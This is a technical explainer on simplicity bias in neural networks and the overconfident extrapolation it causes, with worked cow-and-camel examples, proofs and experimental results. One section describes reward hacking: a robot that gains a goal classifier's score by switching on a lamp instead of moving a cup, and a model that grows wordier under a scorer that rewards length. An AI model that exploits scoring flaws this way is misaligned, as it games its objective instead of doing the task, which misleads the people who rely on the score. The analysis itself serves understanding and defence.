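# Simplicity bias in neural networks as a source of overconfident extrapolation

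## What the training examples leave undecided

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules rather than complex ones that fit the data equally well. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. More than one function almost always matches the examples, and simplicity bias strongly influences which one the network learns. The bias often favors a function that also works on new data, which may be one reason neural networks succeed there. It can also contribute to overconfident extrapolation, which occurs when a network has high confidence in its output for a new input and the training examples do not justify that confidence.

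The usual example is a network trained to label pictures of cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) posed it as a thought experiment. Most cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and later fails on cows on sandy beaches. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a stricter version, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background then both reach perfect accuracy on the training set. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, but the training set contains none.

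The animal here is the intended feature, the property of the input that the designers want the label to depend on. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in later use. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it can't be relied on to hold in later data, so identifying one takes some knowledge from outside the pictures. They look for clues by comparing data from several sources. If 80% of cows stand in pastures in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is visibly unstable. This clue is missing under complete correlation, when the spurious and intended features agree on every training example. Even when the correlation is incomplete, training may put little pressure on the network to stop using the background. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as "a very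 easy signal to use" that "barely hurts the loss".

A cow on sand is a conflicting input because features that agreed in training now point to different labels. It is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. Some out-of-distribution inputs, such as a picture of a tractor, involve no such conflict.

Underspecification occurs when several different rules fit the training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a whole training procedure that could return many networks with equally strong results on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind set aside for testing. They found that networks differing only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, could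 behave differently on tests designed to probe their rules. They distinguish this from cases where the data favour the wrong feature, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected judgements based on information absent from the image, so that the most accurate rule for that dataset had to use them. In the cow and camel example, the intended rule is no less accurate than the other, but training may still return the other.

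### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a number for each label, called a logit. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each (2.72, 9.03 and 1.35) and dividing by the total, which gives 21%, 69% and 10%. The classifier chooses "chicken", the most probable label, and its confidence is that label's probability, 69%.

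Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the chicken example, a step raises the chicken's logit and lowers each of the other two in proportion to the probability given to that label.

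If a blurry photograph has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, a network minimizes its expected loss by reporting exactly those probabilities. But it can learn to do this only from similar examples with different labels. In the cow and camel data, every picture of a green field has the same label, and so does every picture of a cow. Once the network classifies them all correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident.

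Suppose a small model represents each picture with two numbers: *animal*, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and *background*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the cow's logit minus the camel's. With two labels, softmax depends only on this difference, and a difference of 3 gives about 95% confidence in "cow". Every training picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so the two numbers are equal and the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights.

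| Animal weight | Background weight | Confidence on training pictures | Answer for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | cow, 95% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | camel, 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | tie, 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | camel, 73% |
| 4 | 8 | over 99.99% | camel, 98% |

No training picture, and no held-out picture of the same kind, can distinguish the first four settings. The last setting multiplies the weights 1 and 2 by four. This lowers the training loss, but it also raises the probability of "camel" from 73% to 98% without any new evidence about cows on sand. Dive into Deep Learning notes that when such a model already classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without moving the boundary between the labels.

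Gradient descent starting from zero would keep the two weights in this model equal, so the model would give a cow on sand a 50% probability of being a cow. Photographs break this symmetry because the colour of the ground can be read almost directly from the pixels, whereas the shape of an animal takes several layers of computation to extract.

### The choice of rule and the confidence in it

The table shows that the rule a network uses and the confidence it gives are separate matters. The network may go by the animal, the background or a mixture, and its probability on a conflicting input may or may not reflect the fact that other rules fitted the examples equally well. With weights of 1 and 2, it mislabels the cow in the desert, but its confidence is low enough to indicate doubt. With weights of 3 and 0, it gives the right label at 95%, but the training pictures support that figure no better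 than they support 95% for "camel". A fall in accuracy on conflicting inputs therefore does not establish overconfident extrapolation, which requires the confidence itself to be unjustified.

Lee and colleagues argue that belief should be spread over all the rules that fit the training data, since the data give no sufficient reason to prefer one of them. If two rules fit and are weighted equally, the label "cow" should get a probability of 50% for the cow on sand. A person who knows that labels like "cow" normally refer to animals would be much more confident, but that knowledge does not come from the pictures.

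Checking a classifier's calibration does not detect this problem. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but far too confident. On most datasets, this was corrected well by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. The method assumes that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution. In the cow and camel case it could even do harm. A classifier that labels every ordinary picture correctly is calibrated on those pictures only at 100% confidence, and in the small model the rescaling that achieves this also pushes the cow on sand towards 100% "camel". *Harnessing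 Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident mistakes in classifiers that had already been through temperature scaling, so poor calibration could not explain the mistakes it found.

The same weights affect whether a classifier abstains, which means declining to give a label, usually because its confidence is below a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. With a threshold of 90%, a classifier with weights of 1 and 2 would send the cow on sand to a person, while one with weights of 4 and 8 would label the image itself.

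Another possible signal is disagreement within an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task whose predictions are combined or compared. If half the members classify by the animal and half by the background, they will disagree about the cow on sand, and their average prediction will be near 50%. Lee and colleagues object that all the members may use the background, because they share the same bias towards simple functions. Their own method instead trains several rules to disagree on unlabelled pictures. But the differences D'Amour and colleagues measured between random seeds show that ensemble members need not behave alike, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models did better out of distribution than larger single models. Better average accuracy is weaker evidence that members follow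 different rules than disagreement on the conflicting inputs themselves would be.

Programming assistants show a related pattern, although the gap is in the user's request rather than the training data. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The missing details made the models' answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But in one benchmark, ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model, so comparing the attempts would not have warned the user that the description allowed another reading.

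### Why a preference for simple rules often helps

A simple feature is not always spurious. If a designer wanted to classify landscapes, the colour of the ground would be the intended feature and the animals would be a distraction. A network also needs some preference among the rules that fit the training examples, because it could not generalise without one.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on functions that take seven binary inputs and return a binary output. Such a function has 128 possible input combinations. The networks were trained on 64 of these and tested on the rest, and about 2 × 10^19 functions fitted the training half perfectly. A learner choosing among those functions at random did no better than chance on the other half. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, meaning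 that the list of its 128 outputs had a low value on a standard compression measure. When the researchers weakened the networks' simplicity bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, performance on simple targets became significantly worse. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

The benefit therefore depends on the data. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), the data must follow functions that are simple in a sense similar to the network's own bias, and the bias is likely to hurt on more random data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that classical learning theory proves that restricting a learner to a small enough class of rules limits the gap between its training error and its error on new data. Explanations of modern networks appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule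 that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this property to generalisation. They conclude that calling the preference "Occam's razor" hides a substantive assumption about which rules are good.

That argument also applies to confidence. If simple rules are usually right in some domain, there is reason for a network to favour them there, but whether they are usually right has to be checked separately. Accuracy on held-out pictures cannot show whether a simple rule will work for a cow on sand, because those pictures come from the same distribution as the training set.

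Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show that the bias can either lead networks to rely on unreliable features or keep them from doing so. They measure a rule by the bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to record the training labels once the rule is known. The description takes a fixed number of bits, while the labels take more with every example that the rule predicts badly. In their test, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using images that also carried a colour and a watermark. Colour was simple but unreliable, and with little data the networks could rely on it instead of the digit's shape. The watermarks were unreliable too, but using them meant memorising many patterns, so simplicity bias kept the networks from relying on them until the dataset grew large. On this account, a colour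 rule that never errs in training needs no extra bits as examples accumulate, so more data of the same kind would never force a switch to shape.

### What changes when another system maximises the score

A learned reward function is a network trained from examples or comparisons to score outcomes, and another system then maximises that score. One common way to build one, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes, is to collect people's choices between pairs of alternatives, fit a network that predicts those choices, and derive the scores from it. A reward model is a learned reward function that scores a language model's responses. A goal classifier estimates the probability that a state counts as the goal, and that probability can serve as the score.

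Suppose a designer trains a goal classifier for a robot that should put a cup on a shelf. Every positive photograph shows the cup on the shelf and a lamp on, while every negative one shows the cup elsewhere and the lamp off. This resembles the cow and camel problem, but here the robot can create the conflicting input itself by switching on the lamp without moving the cup. Designers would like the classifier to output "yes" only where the positive examples support it. A conservative boundary is meant to achieve this by admitting as little as possible beyond those examples while still following a simple rule.

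Confidence matters here because it can reduce what the robot gains from doing the real task, as the weights from the table show. With a weight of 1 on the cup and 2 on the lamp, switching on the lamp alone scores 73%, and moving the cup as well raises the score to 95%. With weights of 4 and 8, the lamp alone scores 98%, so moving the cup can add at most 2 percentage points.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a system trained to maximise a learned reward "will inevitably find and exploit inaccuracies" in it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a narrower condition, which is that maximisation can go wrong in this way when some bad output scores higher than the best output. A bad output with a middling score can also do damage, because training may stall near it before reaching a better one. The 73% for the lamp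 could therefore still do harm.

Ordinary testing gives little protection because it samples inputs rather than searching for those that score highest. If a classifier wrongly gives a top score to one state in a million, a test on 10,000 random states has about a 1% chance of including such a state. A system that draws ten million random states and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly come across several of these errors, and it will keep one if its false score beats every genuine success. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the search method matters little. If a scorer rewards length without checking correctness properly, training can make a model wordier, selection among candidate answers can favour the long ones, and automatic prompt-writing can add an instruction to elaborate. None of these methods has to represent the flaw to exploit it, and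 the flaw need not lie far from the training data.

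## Proofs and models of why training settles on the simpler rule

After gradient descent, the small cow and camel model favored neither label for a cow on sand because its two features were equally strong. With a stronger background feature, the model becomes confident about the cow on sand as well as about its training pictures.

### Two features of unequal strength

Let every training input be y × (1, 3), where the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The first number is the intended feature and the second is the spurious one. A cow on grass is (1, 3), a camel on sand is (−1, −3), and the conflicting input, a cow on sand, is (1, −3). The model is logistic regression, the same weighted sum as before, and its score is the cow's logit minus the camel's.

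Both weights start at zero, which gives every picture a probability of 50%. Each step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the weights. A cow on grass moves them in that direction, and so does a camel on sand, because its negative label reverses both signs. The weights therefore always have the form c(1, 3), where c grows as training continues. The background, which is the spurious feature, has three times the animal's weight, and the number that this weight multiplies is also three times as large. For a cow on grass, the animal therefore adds c to the score and the background adds 9c, for a total of 10c. For a cow on sand, the background's contribution changes sign, and the score is c − 9c = −8c.

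Suppose training stops when the model is 99% confident on its training pictures. That takes a score of 4.6, so c is 0.46, and the cow on sand gets a score of −3.7, or 97.5% confidence in "camel". Weights of (4.6, 0) would have fitted the training pictures equally well and given the cow on sand 99% confidence in "cow". Gradient descent from zero never reaches those weights, because it finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares among all those that produce a given training score. That sum is 2.1 for the pair it finds and 21 for (4.6, 0).

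By the same arithmetic, if the intended feature has strength 1 and the spurious one has strength k, the score on the conflicting input is −(k² − 1)/(k² + 1) times the score on a training cow.

| Strength of the spurious feature | Confidence in the wrong label, training confidence 99% | Confidence in the wrong label, training confidence 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (tie) | 50% (tie) |
| 1.5 | 85% | 97% |
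| 2 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 99.94% |

The model stays at 50% however long it trains if the strengths are equal. If the background has any advantage, longer training raises the model's confidence in "camel" towards 100%, even though the training set contains no cow on sand.

Other starting weights only delay this. If the weights start at (1.8, −0.6), the model labels the cow on sand correctly until its confidence on the training pictures reaches about 98.9%, then switches to "camel". This switch is an instance of a general result that Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) recount in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*. When a straight boundary can separate the two labels, logistic regression converges from any starting weights to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

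Strength is only one proxy for simplicity. The two rules in this example are equally simple as formulas, since each checks the sign of one number. Strength also depends on how the designer writes the input down. Dividing the second number by 3 before training would make the two numbers equally strong, and dividing it by 9 would make the animal's number stronger, yet the pictures would carry the same information as before. For photographs, the proxy is somewhat plausible because the colour of the ground fills many pixels, but the example assumes the difference in strength without explaining it.

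### When the features sometimes disagree

Real datasets usually contain a few cows on sand. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious feature to dominate anyway. Let α be the fraction of training examples on which the two features agree, and let β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> be the strengths of the spurious and intended features. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

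β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>.

The factor 2α − 1 arises because different examples push the network towards or away from the spurious feature. Before training, the network gives every example a probability of about 50%, so all examples push equally hard. All of them push it towards the intended feature. A fraction α also push it towards the spurious feature and the remaining 1 − α push it away, which leaves a net push of 2α − 1. With 95% agreement, the spurious feature keeps 90% of its strength.

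A feature's strength here means how much it changes the score during a training step, which corresponds to the square of its size in the table. Features of size 1 and 3 have strengths of 1 and 9, so the spurious feature leads whenever α exceeds 5/9. The network would therefore learn the background rule first even if about 44% of the training pictures contradicted it. While the spurious feature leads, the average score on the contradicting pictures moves in the wrong direction, and the network becomes worse on them than it was before training.

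Fazla and Hashemi also treat the case in which the strengths of the animal and the background vary from picture to picture. The network then gets worse at first on a contradicting picture only if that picture's background is strong enough relative to its animal. For example, it might learn a cow on a faint patch of sand early, but not a cow on a bright dune.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that each example's influence on the others stays fixed throughout training, and that the two features have separate parts of the network that share no weights. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not define strength strictly, so the inequality can't be calculated for a set of real photographs. They did observe the predicted order in a 50-layer network learning to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they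 showed it the cut-out bird and the background separately, and its logits rose much faster on the background than on the bird.

The condition covers only the start of training, and in logistic regression the order can later reverse. Suppose that 95% of the pictures are y × (1, 3) and 5% are y × (1, −3). The background's weight rises first, but the misclassified pictures soon dominate the loss and hold it back. It levels off near 0.49, while the animal's weight keeps growing and eventually decides every picture. With 99.9% agreement, the background's weight levels off near 1.15, and the animal's weight takes much longer to overtake it because so few pictures push in its favour. With agreement α, the limit is one-sixth of the natural logarithm of α/(1 − α), which has no finite value when α is 1. A few counterexamples can therefore make a linear model rely on the animal if it trains for long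 enough, but under complete correlation the background's weight keeps growing. A large network, unlike the linear model, can also memorise the few exceptions and go on using the background for everything else.

### Why random weights tend to produce simple functions

Another explanation concerns the network before any training. For example, a unit with one input x, which is 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. If w and b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, each of the two constant functions appears 37.5% of the time and each of the other two 12.5%. The constant functions are more common because more settings of the weights produce them, even though nobody built in a preference for them.

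In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the same effect in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared over and over, although even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts implied that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

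The frequent functions were all simple as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression program can shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs by finding repeated patterns. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results when they measured complexity by the size of the function's shortest logical expression, or by how easily its output changes when an input changes. They also sampled random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by an estimate of how close the inputs lie to a boundary between labels.

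Algorithmic information theory puts an upper limit on a function's probability, of the form 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constants for the network. Each complex function must therefore be improbable. The limit gives the form that a bias would take, but as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that a network is biased. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

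Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use functions of the same kind to explain why the size of the bias matters. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner with no bias almost always ends up with a complex one. In their standard network, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^−K, so the two effects cancelled and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. When they drew the weights from a range eight times as wide, the simplest functions still came up about 10^25 times as often as an average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed one of those.

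Valle Pérez and colleagues extend this to trained networks by assuming that gradient descent picks almost evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data. A function's chance of being learned is then proportional to the share of weight space that produces it. Mingard and colleagues tested a version of this. They predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the random-weight frequencies and each function's errors on the data, and the predictions followed the main trends in networks they trained. They also found that the standard network's most common solution was typically simpler than the function that generated the labels.

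In the cow and camel problem, the account implies that more pictures of the same kind would not help. Both rules fit every such picture, so training does not change the ratio between their probabilities. If the background rule were 10 bits simpler and the 2^−K pattern held, networks would learn it 1,024 times as often as the animal rule. The networks in an ensemble would then almost all agree about the cow on sand. That agreement would be good evidence about the animal only if simpler rules were also about a thousand times as likely to be the ones the designers intended.

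There are two gaps between the experiments and that conclusion. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on the training and test inputs. If none of those inputs is conflicting, the background rule and the animal rule give the same labels and count as one function, so the measurements cannot distinguish them. The definition also ignores the probability the network gives its chosen label. A network could therefore be biased towards simple functions in this sense and have either high or low confidence on the conflicting input.

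### What the proofs establish for two-layer networks

Theorems about small networks describe the training process itself, and some of them determine the scores as well as the labels. A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. With enough neurons, such a network can represent very intricate boundaries.

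Lyu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network ends up with a straight decision boundary. Their network uses the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and trains by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The starting weights must be very small, and a straight boundary must be able to separate the labels. The data must also be symmetric, so that whenever x appears with one label, −x appears with the other.

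The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron turns towards the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, or towards the opposite direction. In the second phase, the neurons grow together, and the network behaves as though it had only two. In the third, it converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. With m neurons, the chance that the random starting weights allow this is at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), which is 99.8% for ten neurons.

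The cow and camel data above, with inputs of y × (1, 3), are symmetric, and a straight boundary separates them. Under the theorem's technical conditions, the two-layer network therefore ends up with the same linear score as logistic regression. Its score on a cow on sand approaches −0.8 times its score on a cow on grass. Since the training scores grow without limit, so does the network's confidence that the cow on sand is a camel. Extra neurons make no difference, because each lines up with one of the same two opposite directions.

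Lyu and colleagues call the result fragile because, without symmetry, the classifier with the largest margin may have a bent boundary. They show how to add three points to any linearly separable dataset so that training still converges to the simpler, straight boundary, even though a bent one would have a larger margin.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, study data in which a simple feature and at least one complex feature can each classify every example correctly. A single cut-off on the simple feature separates the labels, but no single cut-off on any of the complex features does. For instance, a complex feature might lie near 0 for negative examples and near either −1 or +1 for positive ones, so classifying by it takes two cut-offs.

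Their theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with ReLU neurons. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's final output depends only on the simple feature, however many complex ones are available. Harshay Shah and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2020 for a much more specialised dataset. The new theorem implies that if an input combines the simple feature from one example with all the complex features from an example with the opposite label, the network gives it exactly the same score as the first example, and so is just as confident despite the conflicting features.

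The theorem requires each feature to vary independently of the others once the label is fixed, a condition photographs rarely satisfy, so Morwani and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used a pretrained network to turn each bird photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a two-layer classifier on those numbers. Three directions in that 2,048-dimensional space nearly determined the classifier's answers. When the researchers kept a photograph's values along those directions and took everything else from another photograph, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%, but the logits changed by about 25% of their size. On real features, then, the information outside those directions still had some effect on confidence, even though it hardly ever changed the label. A second classifier trained without the three directions still did well, so the first had left useful information unused.

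Both theorems assume that a straight boundary can separate the labels. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that assumption for the early part of training. When the initial weights are small, a few groups of neurons grow much faster than the rest, and the neurons in each group share a direction. The data determine these directions, and adding neurons does not create more. "Simple" here means that a few directions govern the network, whose boundary can still be curved.

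Tsoy and Konstantinov study the end of training on data in four clusters, at the top, bottom, left and right of a plane. The top and bottom clusters share one label and the left and right clusters share the other, so no straight line can separate the two labels. The neurons settle on four directions, one for each cluster, and any others fade away. This part of the result assumes that a network with four neurons converges in a particular way, which the researchers checked by experiment but did not prove. In a network with 4,096 neurons, almost all lined up in the four predicted directions.

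If training keeps strengthening a few features, a network may gradually lose the others. Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for this in an 18-layer network trained on pairs of images, each a handwritten digit above a photograph, with the digit always indicating the photograph's class. At intervals during training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal features and measured how accurately it identified photographs paired with random digits. With light regularisation, which penalises large weights, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th epochs. Without regularisation, its accuracy did not fall, but it needed much larger weights, so the network still held the information about the photographs in a fainter form.

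### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

The theorems about two-layer networks leave out the amount of training data, which is central to the description-length account of Marty and colleagues. In that account, a network learns whichever rule requires fewer total bits to describe the rule and encode the labels.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 bits per example, which is roughly what a rule that is wrong 5% of the time requires. A more complex rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but only 0.05 bits per example. After 1,000 examples, the shortcut's total is 400 bits and the complex rule's is 1,050. The complex rule saves 0.25 bits per example, so it takes 3,600 examples to make up its initial disadvantage of 900 bits. Both totals are then 1,180 bits, and with more examples the complex rule's total is lower.

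The crossover requires more examples as the shortcut becomes more accurate. If the complex rule never errs and the shortcut is wrong once in 1,000 examples, encoding the shortcut's errors adds about 0.011 bits per example, so its total stays smaller until there are about 79,000 examples. Under complete correlation, the totals stay at 100 bits for the shortcut and 1,000 for the complex rule, so there is no crossover.

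To test the account, Marty and colleagues needed to measure how long a description a rule needs. They trained networks on versions of their digit images in which only one feature carried information about the label. As the training set grew, they added up how much worse each network predicted new examples than the fully trained one did. A feature counts as simple here if networks learn it from a few examples, which keeps this total low.

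Marty and colleagues predicted the dataset size at which networks would change features, then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes. In one setting, digit shape determined the label perfectly and colour agreed with it 75% of the time. In another, shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour had no overall link to the label, but its relationship to the label depended on the image's source, which 100 watermark patterns revealed. A network that memorised the patterns could therefore be more accurate than one that relied on shape. They measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it between test images and recording how far accuracy fell. Across all their configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

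That strongly supports the account in the setting they tested, small networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The changes were more gradual than predicted, because the networks used both features near a crossover. The test also doesn't explain why colour has a short description. Marty and colleagues estimated description lengths from how fast similar networks learn each feature, so the account predicts what networks will do with several features from what they do with one. Description length depends on the learner as well as the feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data could shorten the descriptions of complex rules, in which case a pretrained network would stop using a shortcut sooner.

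### Architecture or optimiser

Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes mainly from the network's architecture or from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the architecture's bias the fundamental source, pointing out that networks also generalise well when trained with other optimisers, including some that do not use gradients. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues with a wider range of initial weights support this, since gradient descent did not make up for the bias those networks had lost. They accept, though, that gradient descent can add useful biases of its own, particularly when a network learns new features.

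*Neural Redshift* (2024) also finds a simplicity bias in untrained networks, but not a universal one. It measured simplicity by the frequencies in a function's Fourier decomposition (slow variation counts as simple), by the order of the polynomials needed to describe the function, and by how well its outputs compress. The bias depended on common components: ReLUs, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network). ReLU networks kept their bias at every depth and weight size. With other activation functions, changing the size of the weights could strengthen or weaken the bias. This fits the results of Mingard and colleagues, who had to use a different activation function, tanh, because widening the range of weights barely changed the bias of ReLU networks.

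Tsoy and Konstantinov instead attribute the bias they study to training, specifically to how the two layers' weights affect each other as they grow. The early clustering of neurons depends on small starting weights. Their explanation does not directly contradict the other findings, because the number of neuron directions and the compressibility of a list of outputs are different measures of simplicity.

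The logistic regression example lets us roughly separate the two causes. If we draw its two weights at random from the same bell curve and keep only the pairs that classify every training picture correctly, about 80% of those pairs label the cow on sand "camel". This bias exists without any optimiser. Gradient descent starting from zero raises the figure to 100%. If the two features are equally strong, half of the pairs we keep label the cow "camel" and gradient descent gives a tie, so in this example the optimiser amplifies a bias already present in the form of the input and the model.

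What a designer could change depends on why training settles on the simpler rule. *Neural Redshift* reports that changing the activation functions and weight sizes helped networks learn complex functions such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. It also reports that such changes could reduce reliance on shortcuts. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest changing the length of training, since features from the middle of a run may transfer better to new kinds of data than those from the end.

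## What is proved and measured about confidence far from the training data

Longer training can make the small cow and camel model more confident without new evidence, and so can enlarging the input. Doubling both numbers that describe a picture doubles the model's score. If the model gives 99% confidence to a cow on grass, (1, 3), it gives 99.99% to (2, 6), although no training picture has such values. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep ReLU networks also almost always become more confident as the input is scaled up, once it is large enough.

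### Why confidence tends to 100%

A ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so each neuron is either on or off for any given input. As long as no neuron switches, the "on" neurons output weighted sums and the others output zero. The whole network, however deep, then reduces to one weighted sum per label plus a constant. Because there are only finitely many on-off patterns, the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula, and the network's output bends only where regions meet. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling layers.

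The proof follows an input x outwards along the ray αx as α grows. Every region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each label's logit changes at a fixed rate. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence in that label approaches 100%.

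The argument fails only if two labels tie for the highest rate. Hein and colleagues assume that no region gives two labels identical weights, which they consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Any remaining ties affect a negligible set of directions. The theorem does not determine which label the network will choose or how far out the input must be.

Suppose a classifier has a single input x, is trained on examples between −2 and 2, and has a logit for "cow" that exceeds its logit for "camel" by 0.5x. Within the training range, its confidence in either class is at most 73%, which it reaches for "cow" at x = 2. Outside that range, its confidence in "cow" rises to 99.3% at x = 10 and 99.995% at x = 20.

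Temperature scaling only moves this overconfidence farther from the training data. A temperature of 2 halves the logit gap, so confidence at x = 10 drops to 92%, but it reaches 99.3% again at x = 20. In this example, a temperature of T moves every confidence level T times as far out. Abstaining below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because these distant inputs pass the threshold.

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, become less confident far from the training data. They score an input by its distance from the training examples, and each example contributes less the farther away it is. Suppose there are two labels, and the logit for "cow" exceeds the other by 4 at a training example and by 4e<sup>−d²</sup> at distance d. Confidence is then 98% at the example, 81% at distance 1 and 52% at distance 2. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the labels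 get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove this for any number of labels and call it a very important open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images that belonged to none of those classes. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a confidence of 10%.

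They compared ordinary training with two methods that add noise images to every batch and penalise confidence on them. They made the noise images from random pixels or scrambled training images, which they blurred and then restored to full contrast. The simpler method, CEDA, uses the noise images as they are. The other, ACET, searches near each noise image for a version on which the network is especially confident and penalises confidence there. The table gives average confidence.

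| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The ordinary network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above 10%. ACET fixed the failures on noise without reducing accuracy, and much of the improvement carried over to house numbers. It made no difference on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes. When the networks abstained below a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the ordinary network accepted 78% of the house numbers and the ACET network accepted 12%. They accepted 72% and 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, respectively.

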